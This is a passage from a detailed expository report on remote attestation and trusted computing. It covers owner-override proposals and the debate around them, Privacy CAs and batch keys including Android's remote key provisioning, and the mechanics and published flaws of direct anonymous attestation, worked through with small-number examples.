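Unlimited Freedom also argued that Schoen had blamed the wrong feature, because a word processor could seal its documents against competing programs without attestation. Bechtold, in *Owner Override*, similarly objected that the proposal was too narrow, because a service could accept only programs that know a certain secret and use sealed storage to keep that secret inside its own program.

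Schoen's report contains a partial answer to Bechtold. The service has to deliver its secret to the approved program, and without reliable attestation it can't verify what is receiving it. An owner could use the override to impersonate the approved program and capture the secret. This answer doesn't apply to the word processor, which creates and seals the documents on the owner's computer. On that point, Unlimited Freedom was right about the version of the override that EFF published in 2003.

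Extending the override to sealed data would meet the objection. Schoen's earlier sketch would have let a physically present owner read data that a program had sealed. Kursawe and Stüble intended their substituted register values to prevent lock-in through sealing as well as attestation. They also suggested giving owners the option of knowing the storage root key, which protects the chip's other storage keys. These changes would make the owner's credentials more valuable to a thief, who could use them to read the owner's files as well as to send false reports.

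### Lost services, contracts and the law

Unlimited Freedom argued on economic grounds that Schoen was wrong to assume companies would offer the same services with or without attestation. Some might offer a film or a database only if they could control its use. It also argued that customers could refuse terms they disliked, and competitors could profit by offering better ones. Schoen thought that competition would often be too weak for this. Copyright usually leaves a single source for a given work, so a customer who rejects the terms can't buy the same film or newspaper elsewhere. Who is right depends on how many new services attestation would create and how many existing ones would add restrictions, and neither side had figures for these.

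Bechtold complained that the override was too broad because it would affect every service that has to guard against malicious users, not only films. Members of the Trusted Computing Group gave the example of a company that shares trade secrets with another under a contract that says how the recipient's computers must protect them. The recipient could use an override to break that promise, which would make it worth less.

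Schoen's 2004 comments suggest two ways of keeping such arrangements while making it hard to demand attestations from the general public. One is a chip that only named parties can verify as genuine, after an independent body has certified it for them. Companies with a contract could arrange this offline, but a website could not do so with every visitor. Schoen had not worked out a mechanism.

The other is a "slow attestation", which takes a lot of computing to check. The chip adds a random number to the register values before signing and keeps that number secret. The verifier has to try possible numbers until the signature matches. A 30-bit number has about 1.07 billion possible values, so a computer that tests 100,000 a second would need about an hour and a half on average. A company could do that for a few dozen of its partner's laptops, but a website with a million visitors a day would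 need about 1.5 million hours of computing a day. The verifier could divide the search among many machines, so Schoen preferred a type of puzzle whose steps a computer has to carry out in sequence.

Bechtold also doubted that an override would always be legal. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act and the European Copyright Directive restrict ways of circumventing copy protection, and criminal law might also apply. A built-in override would spare owners from breaking into their own hardware, but an owner who used it to lie to a film service and copy a film might still break the law. In the comments on Freedom to Tinker's *Fixing Trusted Computing* (2003), which endorsed Schoen's proposal, one reader expected hobbyists to sell modification chips that would do the same job as an override. In another comment, a reader warned that hardware attacks cost much more than software attacks and that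 copyright law could deter people from supplying the tools.

### Regulating misuse instead

Bechtold's alternative was to leave the reports truthful and regulate what recipients do with them. A service could refuse a program for security reasons, but not because a competitor made it. AOL, for example, could not have blocked Yahoo's messaging program from its network if the program was just as secure. He found a precedent in the settlement of the US antitrust case against Microsoft, which let the company withhold details of its security and copy-protection technology from other firms, but not simply to prevent competition.

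Under this rule, games and distributed computing projects could still use attestation against dishonest participants. But the rule would be hard to enforce because, as Bechtold acknowledged, companies could present anti-competitive decisions as security measures. The court in the Microsoft case had also noticed this problem. Bechtold thought the United States was unlikely to adopt such a rule soon, and he did not decide which approach was better.

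Schoen considered "security" too vague to separate acceptable from unacceptable reasons. When RealNetworks made songs from its music service play on Apple's iPod, Apple accused it of behaving like a hacker. Apple could describe keeping RealNetworks out as a security goal, while an iPod owner might see only a loss of choice. Schoen wanted the owner to decide whose security counted, whereas Bechtold's rule would leave that to a court or regulator.

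Twenty years later, the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the architecture of internet standards, took the view that a device may attest to a property, such as the involvement of a human user, but should not attest that it runs a specific piece of software (quoted in a letter from the Confidential Computing Consortium, 2023). Someone can check compliance with such a rule by reading the report format, without guessing why a company wants the report. The board also considered attestation valuable for services with restricted access but inappropriate for openly accessible ones. This was only guidance, which a company could ignore.

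### Encrypting the true values for a court

Kursawe and Stüble's version of the override keeps a record of the truth. With the bank as an example, it works as follows:

1. The customer tells the chip to show B, the value for the bank's approved software, whenever it measures A, the value for the customer's own choice.
2. The bank sends a nonce. The chip measures A and puts B in the report.
3. The chip encrypts A with the public key of the TPM's vendor and adds the result to the report.
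4. The chip signs the report. The bank checks the signature and reads B, but it cannot decrypt the other value.
5. Money later goes missing and the customer sues the bank. The vendor or the court decrypts A and learns which software the customer used.

Every report needs to include an encrypted value. If the chip added one only when it made a substitution, the bank could tell which reports contained substitutions. The encryption also has to include fresh randomness. Otherwise the bank could encrypt the values for all the common browsers with the vendor's public key and see which result matched. The signature has to cover the encrypted value, or the customer could replace it with an encrypted copy of B.

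In *Owner Override III*, Bechtold interprets this as a move from what the economic analysis of law calls a property rule to a liability rule. A property rule forbids using something without the holder's consent, while a liability rule allows it but makes the user pay for any harm. Ordinary attestation lets the bank refuse an unapproved browser in advance. The bank can't do this under Kursawe and Stüble's scheme, but a customer who chose an unsupported browser would bear any resulting loss.

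This works for disputes over money between parties who can find each other afterwards. Bechtold doubted that it would be enough for services that need to know the truth before they begin. A film company that sends films only to approved players gains little from learning, after copies have spread, that a player was unapproved. A games company would have to sue individual gamers.

The holder of the decryption key must also be trustworthy. Kursawe and Stüble encrypt the values to the vendor's key and say that the vendor or the court could open them. A vendor with that key could secretly decrypt any report that a bank or website passed on, so the owner's privacy would depend on the vendor refusing to do so. A bank might also write into its terms that customers consent to immediate decryption. If the vendor agreed, the bank would in effect have ordinary attestation again.

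The bank has to trust the vendor too. If the vendor refused to cooperate, went out of business or lost the key, the evidence would be useless. Anyone who stole the key could read every report encrypted to it, including old ones. Giving a court its own key would remove some of the vendor's power, but a manufacturer selling chips worldwide would have to choose which country's court. The key could also be divided so that, say, the vendor and a court must both take part in decryption. That would prevent either from reading reports alone, but it would also let either block decryption.

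### What the industry did with the idea

Schoen wrote in December 2003 that the companies in the Trusted Computing Group had so far "resisted" the override. The group responded to worries about coercion by publishing principles for using the technology, and Stanford CIS's *TCG Best Practices* (2005) dates version 1.0 of them to May 2005. Under the principles, forcing people to use a TPM's functions is inappropriate, but the group presented them as guidance and could not enforce them.

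Schoen had criticised a draft for allowing coercion where it was "completely appropriate". The draft suggested that a bank might not stay solvent for long without attestation, and he replied that banks were already managing without it. He had also pointed out to Intel that its policy on owner control was voluntary, while it bound users of one of its copy-protection technologies with a 49-page contract.

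Stanford CIS was kinder, calling the principles probably the best the group could have agreed on, given that it set standards and did not own the patents needed to implement them. The security researcher Ross Anderson had argued that the group should have organised itself differently and used licences to control how companies applied the technology. Stanford CIS doubted that the members would have pooled their patents or that licences would have kept the system open. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Design, Implementation, and Usage Principles (Best Practices)* still lists "owner control" among the group's aims. Schoen thought the group used such language to mean the power to switch attestation on or off, which he compared to saying that people control a computer because they can turn it on.

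The argument came up again in 2023, when Google proposed Web Environment Integrity, a way for websites to request attestations from visitors' devices. EFF's *WEI?* argued that people should be able to give a website whatever answer it requires, even if a true answer would lead the site to refuse them. It favored keeping attestation off the open web but not banning it altogether, because it might be useful for checking voting machines or the devices of human-rights workers.

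Google was considering a different safeguard, in which Chrome would send no attestation from a "small percentage" of computers that could have provided one. A website that rejected visitors without attestations would then also reject some ordinary Chrome users. This would make a missing attestation less suspicious without letting anyone send a false one. EFF feared that many sites would accept losing those users, or tell them to reset their browsers until attestation worked. It also noted that Google, which earns money from advertising, would benefit from keeping the percentage low.

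Google abandoned the proposal after a public outcry, according to an essay that EFF and the writer Cory Doctorow both published in June 2026, titled *Google's new remote attestation scheme* on Doctorow's site. The essay opposes an experimental Google service that uses attestations from Android phones and could help companies block phones running independent versions of Android. One objection is that the phone's owner cannot "modify or override" the part that signs the attestations. Doctorow had earlier tagged *Demon-haunted computers are back, baby* (2024) with "owner override".

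## Hiding a chip behind a certificate authority or a shared key

An owner override protects the owner by letting the chip misreport its software. Another approach keeps the report truthful but hides which chip signed it. The two simplest ways to hide the chip are to have an authority vouch for a temporary key or to put the same key in many chips.

### The Privacy CA, message by message

The Trusted Computing Group's first method for TPMs relies on a trusted third party called a Privacy CA (certificate authority), which Camenisch (2007), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained*, describes. If the accelerator from the earlier example used one, the exchange would go like this:

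1. The accelerator generates a new attestation key pair and sends the public half to the authority, along with its endorsement key.
2. The authority checks the endorsement key against its list of genuine chips.
3. The authority sends back a certificate that leaves out the endorsement key, encrypted so that only this chip can read it.
4. The accelerator decrypts the certificate, but releases it only if the attestation key is its own. Otherwise the operator could get a certificate for a key made in software.
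5. The regulator sends a nonce and gets back the signed report with the certificate, which leads to the authority's root key instead of the manufacturer's.

Afterwards, the parties know different things:

| Party | What it knows | What the keys don't tell it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The endorsement key, the attestation key and the time of the request | What the report contains and who receives it |
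| Regulator | The attestation key, the authority's name and the report | Which chip signed |
| Two readers who compare reports | Whether the same attestation key signed both | Whether one chip signed both, if it used a different key for each |
| Authority and regulator together | Which chip signed which report | Nothing |

The third row means that an accelerator needs a separate attestation key for each reader, and a new one for each report if the regulator shouldn't be able to link September's figures to October's. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes standards for passwordless login, includes the same model in its specifications. Its *FIDO Key Attestation* (2015) calls the endorsement key a "global correlation handle" and lets a device request a new attestation key for each login it creates.

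### What the authority can give away

Suppose the authority's log shows that the chip with endorsement key E17 requested a certificate for attestation key A52, and the regulator has a report signed with A52. If the regulator sees the log, it knows which chip sent the report, and it can identify the chip behind every other report the log covers.

Camenisch points out that the effect is the same whether the authority willingly shares its log with the verifier or the records reach the verifier some other way. A hacker could steal them, or a court could order the authority to hand them over. An operator hiding its chips from a regulator should worry most about a court order, because the state that receives the reports may also have legal power over the authority.

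An authority can promise to keep no records. The Janssen Project's *Platform Authenticator Support* describes Apple's version for website logins, in which the authority issues a certificate for each login and doesn't store the data it receives. Someone who broke into such an authority would learn nothing about past requests. But outsiders can't easily confirm that an authority deletes its data, and a court might order it to start keeping records.

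Deleting the log also makes stolen keys harder to deal with. If someone extracts a chip's endorsement key and publishes it, the authority can remove that key from its list of genuine chips. But without a log, it can't tell which certificates it has already issued to the thief, so it has to wait for them to expire. The authority can also refuse a chip that makes suspiciously many requests, which only requires counting the requests for each endorsement key. Camenisch leaves the limit on requests to each authority's risk policy. A low limit would stop a thief sooner but might cut off an honest chip that reports to many verifiers.

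The authority also has to be online whenever a chip needs a new key. Certificate authorities normally keep their most important signing keys offline, where attackers can't reach them over a network. A Privacy CA needs similar security while answering requests all day. If it goes down, chips without a valid certificate can't attest until it returns. Chips can reduce this risk by collecting certificates in advance.

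Whoever runs the authority can approve fake chips and shut out real ones. A regulator would be unlikely to want the chips' operator to have that power. A manufacturer running the authority would also see how often each chip requests a new key. An independent body would avoid some of these conflicts of interest, but it would still hold the information that links chips to reports.

### One key for 100,000 devices

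A manufacturer can do without the authority by installing the same attestation key in many devices. The devices' signatures all verify with the same public key, so a verifier can't tell which device signed. Camenisch explains that a single key for every TPM would never work in practice, because once someone extracted it from one chip and published it, verifiers could no longer distinguish real TPMs from fakes. Manufacturers therefore divide their devices into batches, each with its own key.

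The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Authenticator Security Requirements* (2026), a review draft, covers the phones and security keys that people use to log in, which it calls authenticators. If consumer authenticators share an attestation key, each group must contain at least 100,000 devices. A manufacturer that makes fewer must give them all the same key. The rule is meant to stop websites from using the key to recognise a particular person's device. Websites can still learn what kind of device it is, because at all but the lowest security level each attestation certificate must belong to a single model. According to Yubico's *WebAuthn Attestation and Authenticator Metadata*, all YubiKey 5 devices from one production batch have the same certificate.

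In a batch of 100,000 devices, the anonymity set is at most 100,000, and a reader who knows nothing else has a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing which device signed a report. Other information often shrinks this set. If 2% of the batch still runs firmware 4.0, a report showing that version must come from one of 2,000 devices. If only five of those are in the country the report came from, the anonymity set is five.

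If an attacker extracts the key from one device, the verifier must either reject all 100,000 devices that share it or accept the attacker's forged attestations.

Smaller batches limit this damage but provide less anonymity. Let N be the number of devices sold, n the batch size and p the chance that someone extracts the key from any given device. If extractions are independent, the expected number of devices that verifiers must reject is

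N × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

The table uses 10 million devices and a made-up extraction risk of one in a million.

| Batch size (largest possible anonymity set) | Chance that a given batch's key leaks | Expected number of devices rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | about 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | about 950,000 |
| 10 million | over 99.99% | almost all 10 million |

As long as leaks are rare, making batches ten times larger means losing about ten times as many devices. But real extractions may not be independent. A design flaw could expose the keys of every batch of a model, and small batches would then save few devices. The risk of a leak also rises with batch size, because a key that works for more devices is more worth stealing.

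Engineers argued about this trade-off while drafting WebAuthn, the web standard that lets sites use these devices. *Reference the FIDO 100k batch sizes* (Langley, 2018) added FIDO's figure to the draft as guidance in January 2018. A year later, Ackermann (2019) objected to advice that favoured large batches, because if a manufacturer put one key in ten million devices, a single compromise would mean revoking all ten million. Ackermann suggested asking for batches large enough to protect privacy but small enough to limit the number of users a leak would affect. Lindemann (2019) wanted an upper limit of perhaps a few million. He thought direct anonymous attestation, which gives each device its own key but hides which device signed, offered a better combination of privacy and security.

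Lundberg replied that a leaked key wasn't necessarily a disaster, and that the damage would depend on how soon someone discovered the leak and how each website used attestation. People register devices with websites fairly rarely, so many users might not notice that their device's key was no longer accepted. This is a reasonable defence for login devices, which attest when someone registers them. It would be much weaker for accelerators that attest every month, because the whole batch would fail its next report.

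### How Android moved away from shared keys

Android phones use attestation to show that an app's cryptographic keys are in secure hardware. An earlier version of Android's rules, which still appears in Unplugged's *Keys and Credentials*, required manufacturers to share attestation keys among enough phones that nobody could use the keys to identify a device. One way to comply was to use a single key for the first 100,000 units of a product, after which each further 100,000 could have a different one.

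When one of these factory-installed keys leaked, Google had to revoke it, which could seriously affect people whose phones used it, as more and more services relied on attestation (Bires, 2022, *Upgrading Android Attestation*). The owners couldn't fix the problem without having the manufacturer repair the phone (XDA Developers, *Google’s Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13*). Google therefore decided to replace the keys.

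Under the new system, each phone generates its own permanent key pair, and the manufacturer sends the public half to Google. When the phone first goes online, it generates a set of attestation keys and signs a request with its permanent key. Google's servers check the request and return certificates for the attestation keys. The phone uses a different key for each app and requests new certificates when the old ones expire or run out. Google made the system optional in Android 12 and planned to require it from Android 13.

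So Google now acts as a Privacy CA for these phones. Certificates generally last up to two months and each phone keeps a supply, so a short outage at Google shouldn't affect most users. If someone steals an attestation key, verifiers have to reject only that phone's key instead of a whole batch's, and its certificate soon expires anyway. Google can also stop issuing certificates to phones whose software it knows is exploitable, and resume after an update.

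Accordingly, the core requirement on attestation keys in the Android Open Source Project's *Compatibility Definition* for Android 17 no longer mentions 100,000 units. Under it, manufacturers need only prevent anyone from using the keys as permanent device identifiers. A key that belongs to one phone can meet this requirement if the phone regularly replaces it.

But this change requires phone owners to trust Google not to link the keys to their phones. Bires wrote that Google couldn't do so, because the server that checked a phone's identity never saw its attestation keys. An early version of *Remote Provisioning HAL*, a design document from the Android Open Source Project, explains how this worked. The phone encrypted its identity and a secret so that only the first server could read them. It also used the secret to compute a tag for its list of attestation keys. The first server checked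 the identity and passed the secret to a second server, which used it to check the tag and then certified the keys. The second server never learned which phone had made the request.

This made linking harder, but calling it "not possible" was too strong. Both servers handled the same secret, so Google could have matched their records if each had kept a copy. According to the design document, preventing such abuse depends on how the servers are built.

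Android 14 introduced a simpler message format. OmniROM's *Remote Provisioning Changelog*, a copy of the project's own list of changes, shows that the request no longer has an encrypted part and is now a single signed object. A server that checks the signature in the usual way therefore receives the phone's identity and the attestation keys together. The later version of the Android Open Source Project's *Remote Provisioning HAL* no longer describes two servers. Google may still separate the information after it arrives, but the format no longer does, so phone owners depend more on Google's internal practices.

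Phones with the old keys are also still in use. Bayton's *Key attestation root certificate change* says that phones using the new system had moved to a new root certificate by 10 April 2026, while older phones that can't replace their factory keys will stay on the old root indefinitely. A verifier has to trust both roots to accept both groups of phones.

### When one buyer has the whole batch

A batch certificate always reveals the batch, which is fairly harmless if the 100,000 devices belong to 100,000 people. FIDO's minimum batch size applies to consumer devices, which the FIDO Alliance defines as those sold on the open market. A batch will therefore normally have many owners, although the rule doesn't set a minimum number of them.

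Accelerators are different because a single company can buy 100,000 of them for one data centre. If they all come from the same batch, every report has an anonymity set of 100,000 chips but only one possible owner. The manufacturer can identify the owner from its sales records. Anyone else needs only one report known to come from the company, because every other report with that certificate must then come from it too. The certificate for AMD's provider-level key names the cloud provider directly.

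Having two or three buyers in a batch doesn't help much. If one company has 95,000 of the chips and another has 5,000, and all the chips report equally often, a reader who guesses the larger company will be right 95% of the time.

When a manufacturer sells devices directly to a company, the FIDO Alliance allows each device to carry a unique identifier with its own private key, instead of a batch key, so that the company can recognise the device when an employee registers it. To avoid showing the identifier to every website, the manufacturer can restrict it to a fixed list of sites, or the company can use its managed browsers to control which sites may request it.

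An accelerator manufacturer could hide which customer has a chip by mixing chips from different batches before shipping them. If it made 100 equal batches and gave every customer the same share of each, a chip's certificate would no longer identify its customer. If one batch's key leaked, each customer would lose only 1% of its accelerators, whereas a customer that had bought only that batch would lose all of them. But customers would depend on one another's security, because someone who extracted a key at one company's data centre could make verifiers reject chips at every other customer.

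## Direct anonymous attestation: proving that a chip is genuine without naming it

A Privacy CA knows which chip received which key, and if a key shared by 100,000 chips leaks from one, it can no longer be trusted for any of them. *Direct Anonymous Attestation* (Brickell, Camenisch and Chen, 2004) proposes a scheme that avoids both weaknesses. Each chip has its own secret, and an issuer admits the chip to a group of genuine chips. Anyone who checks a signature learns that a member of the group made it, but neither they nor the issuer can tell which one.

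The Trusted Computing Group adopted direct anonymous attestation (DAA) for version 1.2 of the TPM. DAA is a variant of the group signature, which lets any member of a group sign on the group's behalf. Unlike an ordinary group signature, DAA gives nobody a key that can "open" a signature and identify the signer, so a court could not order the issuer to use one.

### How a chip joins the group

The issuer can be the chip's manufacturer or anyone else who can recognise genuine endorsement keys. Its public key contains a large number n, which is the product of two secret primes, and three further numbers, R, S and Z. In outline, the exchange that Camenisch describes goes like this:

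1. The chip picks a random secret f and a second random number v′. It computes U = R^f × S^v′ mod n, where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. The second number hides f, so the chip can safely send U to the issuer.
2. The issuer encrypts a fresh random number with the chip's public endorsement key. The chip decrypts it and returns a hash of that number and U together. This ties U to a genuine chip, because no other chip could have decrypted the number.
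3. The chip proves that it knows the two numbers inside U, without revealing them.
4. The issuer picks a prime e and a number v″, and computes A = (Z / (U × S^v″))^(1/e) mod n. It sends back A, e and v″ with a proof that it computed A correctly.
5. The chip adds v′ and v″ to get v.

Together, A, e and v are the issuer's signature on f. They satisfy

A^e × R^f × S^v = Z (mod n)

Computing the root in step 4 requires the secret primes, so only the issuer can produce such a signature. But the issuer never sees f or v. The full scheme splits f into two 104-bit halves, which lets the issuer use smaller primes and so do less work.

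The chip also sends the issuer a pseudonym computed from f and the issuer's name. The issuer uses it to check whether f is on a list of leaked secrets and to refuse a chip that repeatedly returns with new values of f.

A chip needs to join only once, whereas a Privacy CA has to certify every new attestation key. However, the security argument only covers an issuer that runs joins one after another or in small batches of perhaps 20 to 30, so a manufacturer would have to schedule them.

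### Signing and checking a report

Suppose the accelerator from the earlier example has joined such a group and the regulator asks for October's report. The regulator sends a nonce as before. The accelerator and its host then choose a number ζ, the base, and publish

N = ζ^f mod Γ

where Γ is a large prime. They also disguise the issuer's signature. They pick a random w, replace A with A × S^(−w) and replace v with v + e × w. The changes cancel out, so the new values satisfy the same equation, but the issuer wouldn't recognise the new A.

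Finally, they produce a zero-knowledge proof that the signer knows values of e, f and v that satisfy the issuer's equation, and that N contains the same f. The proof convinces the regulator of both facts without revealing e, f or v.

A TPM can use DAA to sign the public half of an attestation key, then use that key to sign reports. The DAA signature includes a marker showing whether the chip generated the signed message or the host supplied it. Without the marker, the host could submit a key made in software and get back a signature that appeared to prove the key was in a chip.

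The regulator checks the proof with the issuer's public key. If it asked for a particular base, it confirms that the signer used that base. It then compares N with the values that known leaked secrets would produce.

The regulator therefore learns which issuer public key the chip joined under, and the anonymity set can't be larger than the number of chips that share that key. A manufacturer that used a separate key for each customer would reveal the customer in every report. If it used a separate key for each chip, there would be no anonymity. Operators can guard against this by comparing their chips' issuer keys with those of other operators.

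### An example with small numbers

In the parameters that Camenisch suggests, Γ has 1,632 bits, or nearly 500 decimal digits, but the arithmetic works the same way with remainders modulo 23. The first eleven powers of 2 are then 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1. These numbers form a subgroup of order 11, so multiplying any two of them gives another number on the list. Because the powers repeat every 11 steps, calculations on exponents use remainders modulo 11.

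Let the chip's secret be f = 7. It produces a different N for each base:

Base 2: N = 2^7 = 128 = 13 (mod 23)

Base 3: N = 3^7 = 2,187 = 2 (mod 23)

The chip can prove that it knows the exponent behind 13 with a method named after the cryptographer Claus Schnorr:

1. The chip picks a random number r = 5 and sends t = 2^5 = 32 = 9 (mod 23).
2. The reader sends a random challenge, c = 3.
3. The chip replies with s = r − c × f = 5 − 21 = −16 = 6 (mod 11).
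4. The reader computes 2^6 × 13^3 = 18 × 12 = 216 = 9 (mod 23), which matches t.

The check works because 13 is 2^f. The left side is therefore 2^(r − cf) × 2^(cf), which equals 2^r.

The chip has to send t before it knows the challenge. Someone who doesn't know f can prepare a t that works for one guessed challenge, which gives a 1 in 11 chance of success here. Anyone who can answer two challenges for the same t must know f. For c = 4, the correct reply would be 10, and 6 − 10 = −4 = 7 (mod 11), which is the secret f. For the same reason, a chip must never use the same r twice.

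The reader doesn't learn f from a single exchange, because it could have made up the same three numbers on its own. It could pick s = 6 and c = 3 and then calculate t = 9. A made-up exchange contains no information about f beyond what N already reveals, so a real one doesn't either.

In a signature, the chip and host compute the challenge themselves by hashing t together with the nonce, the message and the other public values. They can't choose t to suit the challenge, because changing t changes the hash.

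To show that two equations contain the same secret, the chip uses the same r and the same reply in both. With base 3, r = 5 gives t = 3^5 = 13, and the reply of 6 passes again, since 3^6 × 2^3 = 16 × 8 = 128 = 13 (mod 23). A chip wouldn't normally show this for two of its own pseudonyms, because doing so would link them. In DAA, the second equation is the one for the issuer's signature, so the reader can be sure that the issuer signed the f inside N.

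The toy example omits the issuer's signature, and anyone could find the secret by trying all eleven exponents. Real groups are much larger; Camenisch's parameters, for example, give a subgroup with about 4 × 10^62 members.

### Detecting a leaked secret

If someone extracts a chip's secret and publishes it, verifiers can add it to a list. Suppose the list contains 4, 7 and 10, and a report arrives with base 3 and N = 2. The verifier raises 3 to each listed power modulo 23 and gets 12, 2 and 8. The second result matches N, so the verifier rejects the report. The test works for any base, including a random one, but the verifier must repeat the calculation whenever the base changes.

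No central authority has to approve the list. Whoever publishes a leaked secret can also publish the issuer's signature on it, and anyone can check that the signature matches the secret. Nobody can add an honest chip to the list without knowing its secret.

The test can't detect a thief who keeps the secret private. It also weakens the anonymity of the chip's owner, because anyone who kept old reports can run the same calculation on them and pick out those that came from that chip, including reports from before the theft. The issuer can identify the chip by comparing the secret with the pseudonyms it received during joining.

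A verifier can also look for a pseudonym that turns up suspiciously often, which could mean that many fake chips are using one stolen secret. This works only if the chip uses the same base each time. Intel's EPID adds a way to revoke a chip even if nobody has learned its secret.

### Random bases, basenames and pseudonyms

The choice of base determines which reports a reader can link. If the host picks a new random base for each report, N is different every time and the reader can't link the reports. If the base stays the same, N does too, and the reader can tell that one chip signed the reports, but not which chip.

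A basename is an agreed label, such as "regulator, October", which the host hashes and converts into a base. In the toy example, the host converts the hash by squaring it, because the square of any number from 1 to 22 is in the subgroup. If the October label hashes to 5, the base is 25 = 2 (mod 23). If the November label hashes to 7, the base is 49 = 3 (mod 23). The chip's pseudonym is therefore 13 in October and 2 in November. The regulator would notice if the chip reported twice in October but couldn't connect that month's reports with November's.

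The hash prevents a reader from choosing related bases. Modulo 23, for example, 3 equals 2^8. A reader who knows this can raise October's pseudonym, 13, to the eighth power and get November's, 2. In a group of realistic size, nobody knows how two hashed bases are related. The chip also checks that the base is in the right subgroup. Base 22 isn't. Its powers alternate between 22 and 1, so N would reveal whether f is odd or even.

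| Base | Reports that can be linked | Can a reader spot an overused secret? |
|---|---|---|
| New random base for each report | None | No |
| One label for each reader and month | Those sent to that reader in that month | Yes, within the month |
| One permanent label for each reader | All those sent to that reader | Yes |
| One permanent label shared by several readers | All those sent to any of them | Yes |

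A reader can require a basename and reject chips that use a random base, just as a website can reject visitors who decline to attest.

Camenisch suggests a way to check for overuse while revealing less. The chip first attests under a long-lived basename. If its pseudonym hasn't appeared too often, the chip receives a single-use credential, which it then uses with a random base to obtain the actual service. The service can be confident that the chip isn't a known fake, but it can't link one visit to the next.

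Some systems don't need basenames. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO ECDAA Algorithm* (2022) omits them from its version of DAA because a login device already has a separate key for each website, and a pseudonym that persisted across websites would let those sites link a user's accounts.

### How the chip and its host share the work

A TPM is a small, slow chip, so the scheme moves as much calculation as possible to the host. The chip keeps f and v, and the host keeps A and e, so neither has the complete credential. To sign, the chip does the steps that involve f and v and passes the results to the host, which disguises A and completes the proof.

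The chip performs every step that needs f, so a host infected with malware cannot attest without the chip. The host receives only replies masked by random numbers, like the 6 in the example. It can safely handle the steps that only protect anonymity, because a dishonest host could destroy anonymity anyway.

All of the chip's messages pass through the host, so dishonest software there can attach a serial number to each one. It could also identify the chip less openly, for instance by using the same "random" base every time. The chip would then produce the same N in each report, and a reader who knew the base was being reused could link the reports. No signature scheme inside the chip can prevent this. Once the owner removes the dishonest software, new reports are anonymous again.

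Whether this matters for accelerators depends on who wants the anonymity. An operator that wants to hide its chips' identities from a regulator controls the host and has no reason to reveal them. A cloud customer may not want outsiders to know which machines it rents, but the operator's host could reveal that in every report. Malware on the host could also identify the chips without the operator or the customer knowing.

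### What the proofs establish

Mathematical arguments support two main claims about the 2004 scheme. The first is that nobody can produce a valid signature without a chip that has joined the group. This depends on the strong RSA assumption, which is that, given n and a random number u, nobody can feasibly find a number x and an exponent e greater than 1 such that x^e equals u modulo n. Anyone who could do this might be able to forge the issuer's signatures without knowing the secret primes.

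The second claim is that signatures under different bases can't be linked to each other or to the chip's original join. It depends on the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption, which roughly means that someone who sees a chip's pseudonyms under two unrelated bases can't tell them from two random members of the group. The arguments for both claims also use the random oracle model, which treats the hash function as if its outputs were truly random.

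*Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes* (Smyth, Ryan and Chen, 2015) explains that different claims require different parties to be honest. Anonymity should hold even if the issuer is dishonest. But a dishonest issuer can undermine pseudonyms by giving someone a new credential for every signature, so that no two signatures carry the same pseudonym. A regulator that relies on pseudonyms therefore has to trust the issuer not to do this for a favoured operator.

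### A flaw when the issuer is also the reader

Smyth, Ryan and Chen (2008), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)*, found that the original scheme could reveal the identity of a chip that used a basename. The chip gives the issuer a pseudonym when it joins and gives the reader one when it signs. Each pseudonym uses a base computed from the recipient's name, so the two pseudonyms match if the issuer and reader have the same name. In the toy example, if the issuer recorded that the chip with endorsement key E17 sent 13, it could tell that a later report containing 13 came from that chip.

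The issuer and reader could agree on a name in order to spy on users, but the problem could also arise innocently. An online service might register its own users and later verify them, and it would naturally use one name for both. The same could happen with an accelerator manufacturer that issues credentials and also collects reports.

To fix this, the host puts a 0 in front of the name before hashing it for the join and a 1 before hashing it for a signature, so the same name always gives two unrelated bases.

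The 2015 analysis re-examined the flaw using ProVerif, a program that automatically searches for attacks on a protocol, and showed that an outsider who only listens to the messages could also exploit it. The repaired scheme passed the test. ProVerif assumes the underlying cryptography is perfect, so this result rules out attacks that rearrange or compare messages but not attacks on the mathematics.

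The 2008 paper also pointed out that DAA didn't specify who may use a basename or for what. A company could use one basename for two services and link a customer's activity on both. The owner's computer could keep a list of approved basenames, but the paper described that as unrealistic for ordinary users who deal with many services. Keeping such a list would be much easier for a data centre that reports to three or four bodies.

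### Faults in the TPM 2.0 version

TPM 2.0 replaced the original arithmetic with elliptic curves, which are much more efficient. It gives the host a few general commands that can support several kinds of DAA. *One TPM to Bind Them All* (Camenisch, Chen et al., 2017) described serious faults in these commands, most of which other researchers had already noticed.

One fault let the host choose a number and have the chip raise it to the power of its secret, f. The chip didn't return the result directly, but the host could calculate it from the t and s in a Schnorr proof. Suppose the host in the toy example submits 2 and works out 13. It can then submit 13 and work out 13^7 = 9, which is 2^(7²). Repeating this gives it a series of numbers that makes f much easier to find. On a common 256-bit curve, the fault could reduce the security from 128 bits to 85. An attack would still take a lot of work,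 but roughly nine trillion times less than at 128 bits.

It also endangered old reports. For example, an attacker who had saved an anonymous report with base 3 and N = 2 could later break into a server and have its chip raise 3 to the chip's secret power. If the result was 2, the report came from that chip.

The published proof that a host can't forge signatures also contained an error, and Camenisch and colleagues thought the claim was impossible to prove for the existing commands. That doesn't mean anyone knew how to forge a signature. *Anonymous Attestation Using the Strong Diffie Hellman Assumption Revisited* (Camenisch, Drijvers and Lehmann, 2016) had already reported errors in the security proofs of several other DAA schemes.

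Earlier repairs created new problems. One had the chip mix a random number of its own into each signature, which made a proof possible. But the number appeared in the finished signature, and a malicious chip could use it to leak an encrypted serial number, which would look random to everyone except the chip's maker. According to Camenisch's 2007 description, signatures from the original scheme also contain a random number from the chip, so an owner who distrusts the manufacturer can't be sure of anonymity there either.

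Another repair made the host prove that each base was safe before the chip would use it. This was too demanding for a TPM and prevented EPID's form of revocation. A third repair had the chip compute the base itself by hashing a label, so the host couldn't pick a harmful one. Slides from IBM (2016) favour this approach, provided it works with both of the main kinds of DAA that TPM 2.0 supports. It didn't work with existing schemes of one kind, because the issuer had to choose the base.

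The 2017 paper proposed revised commands, with new proofs, that keep both kinds and close the hidden channel. By then the Trusted Computing Group had adopted some of the changes and was reviewing the rest. A draft of the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO ECDAA Algorithm* (2018) also includes the fixes for the chosen bases and for malicious chips.

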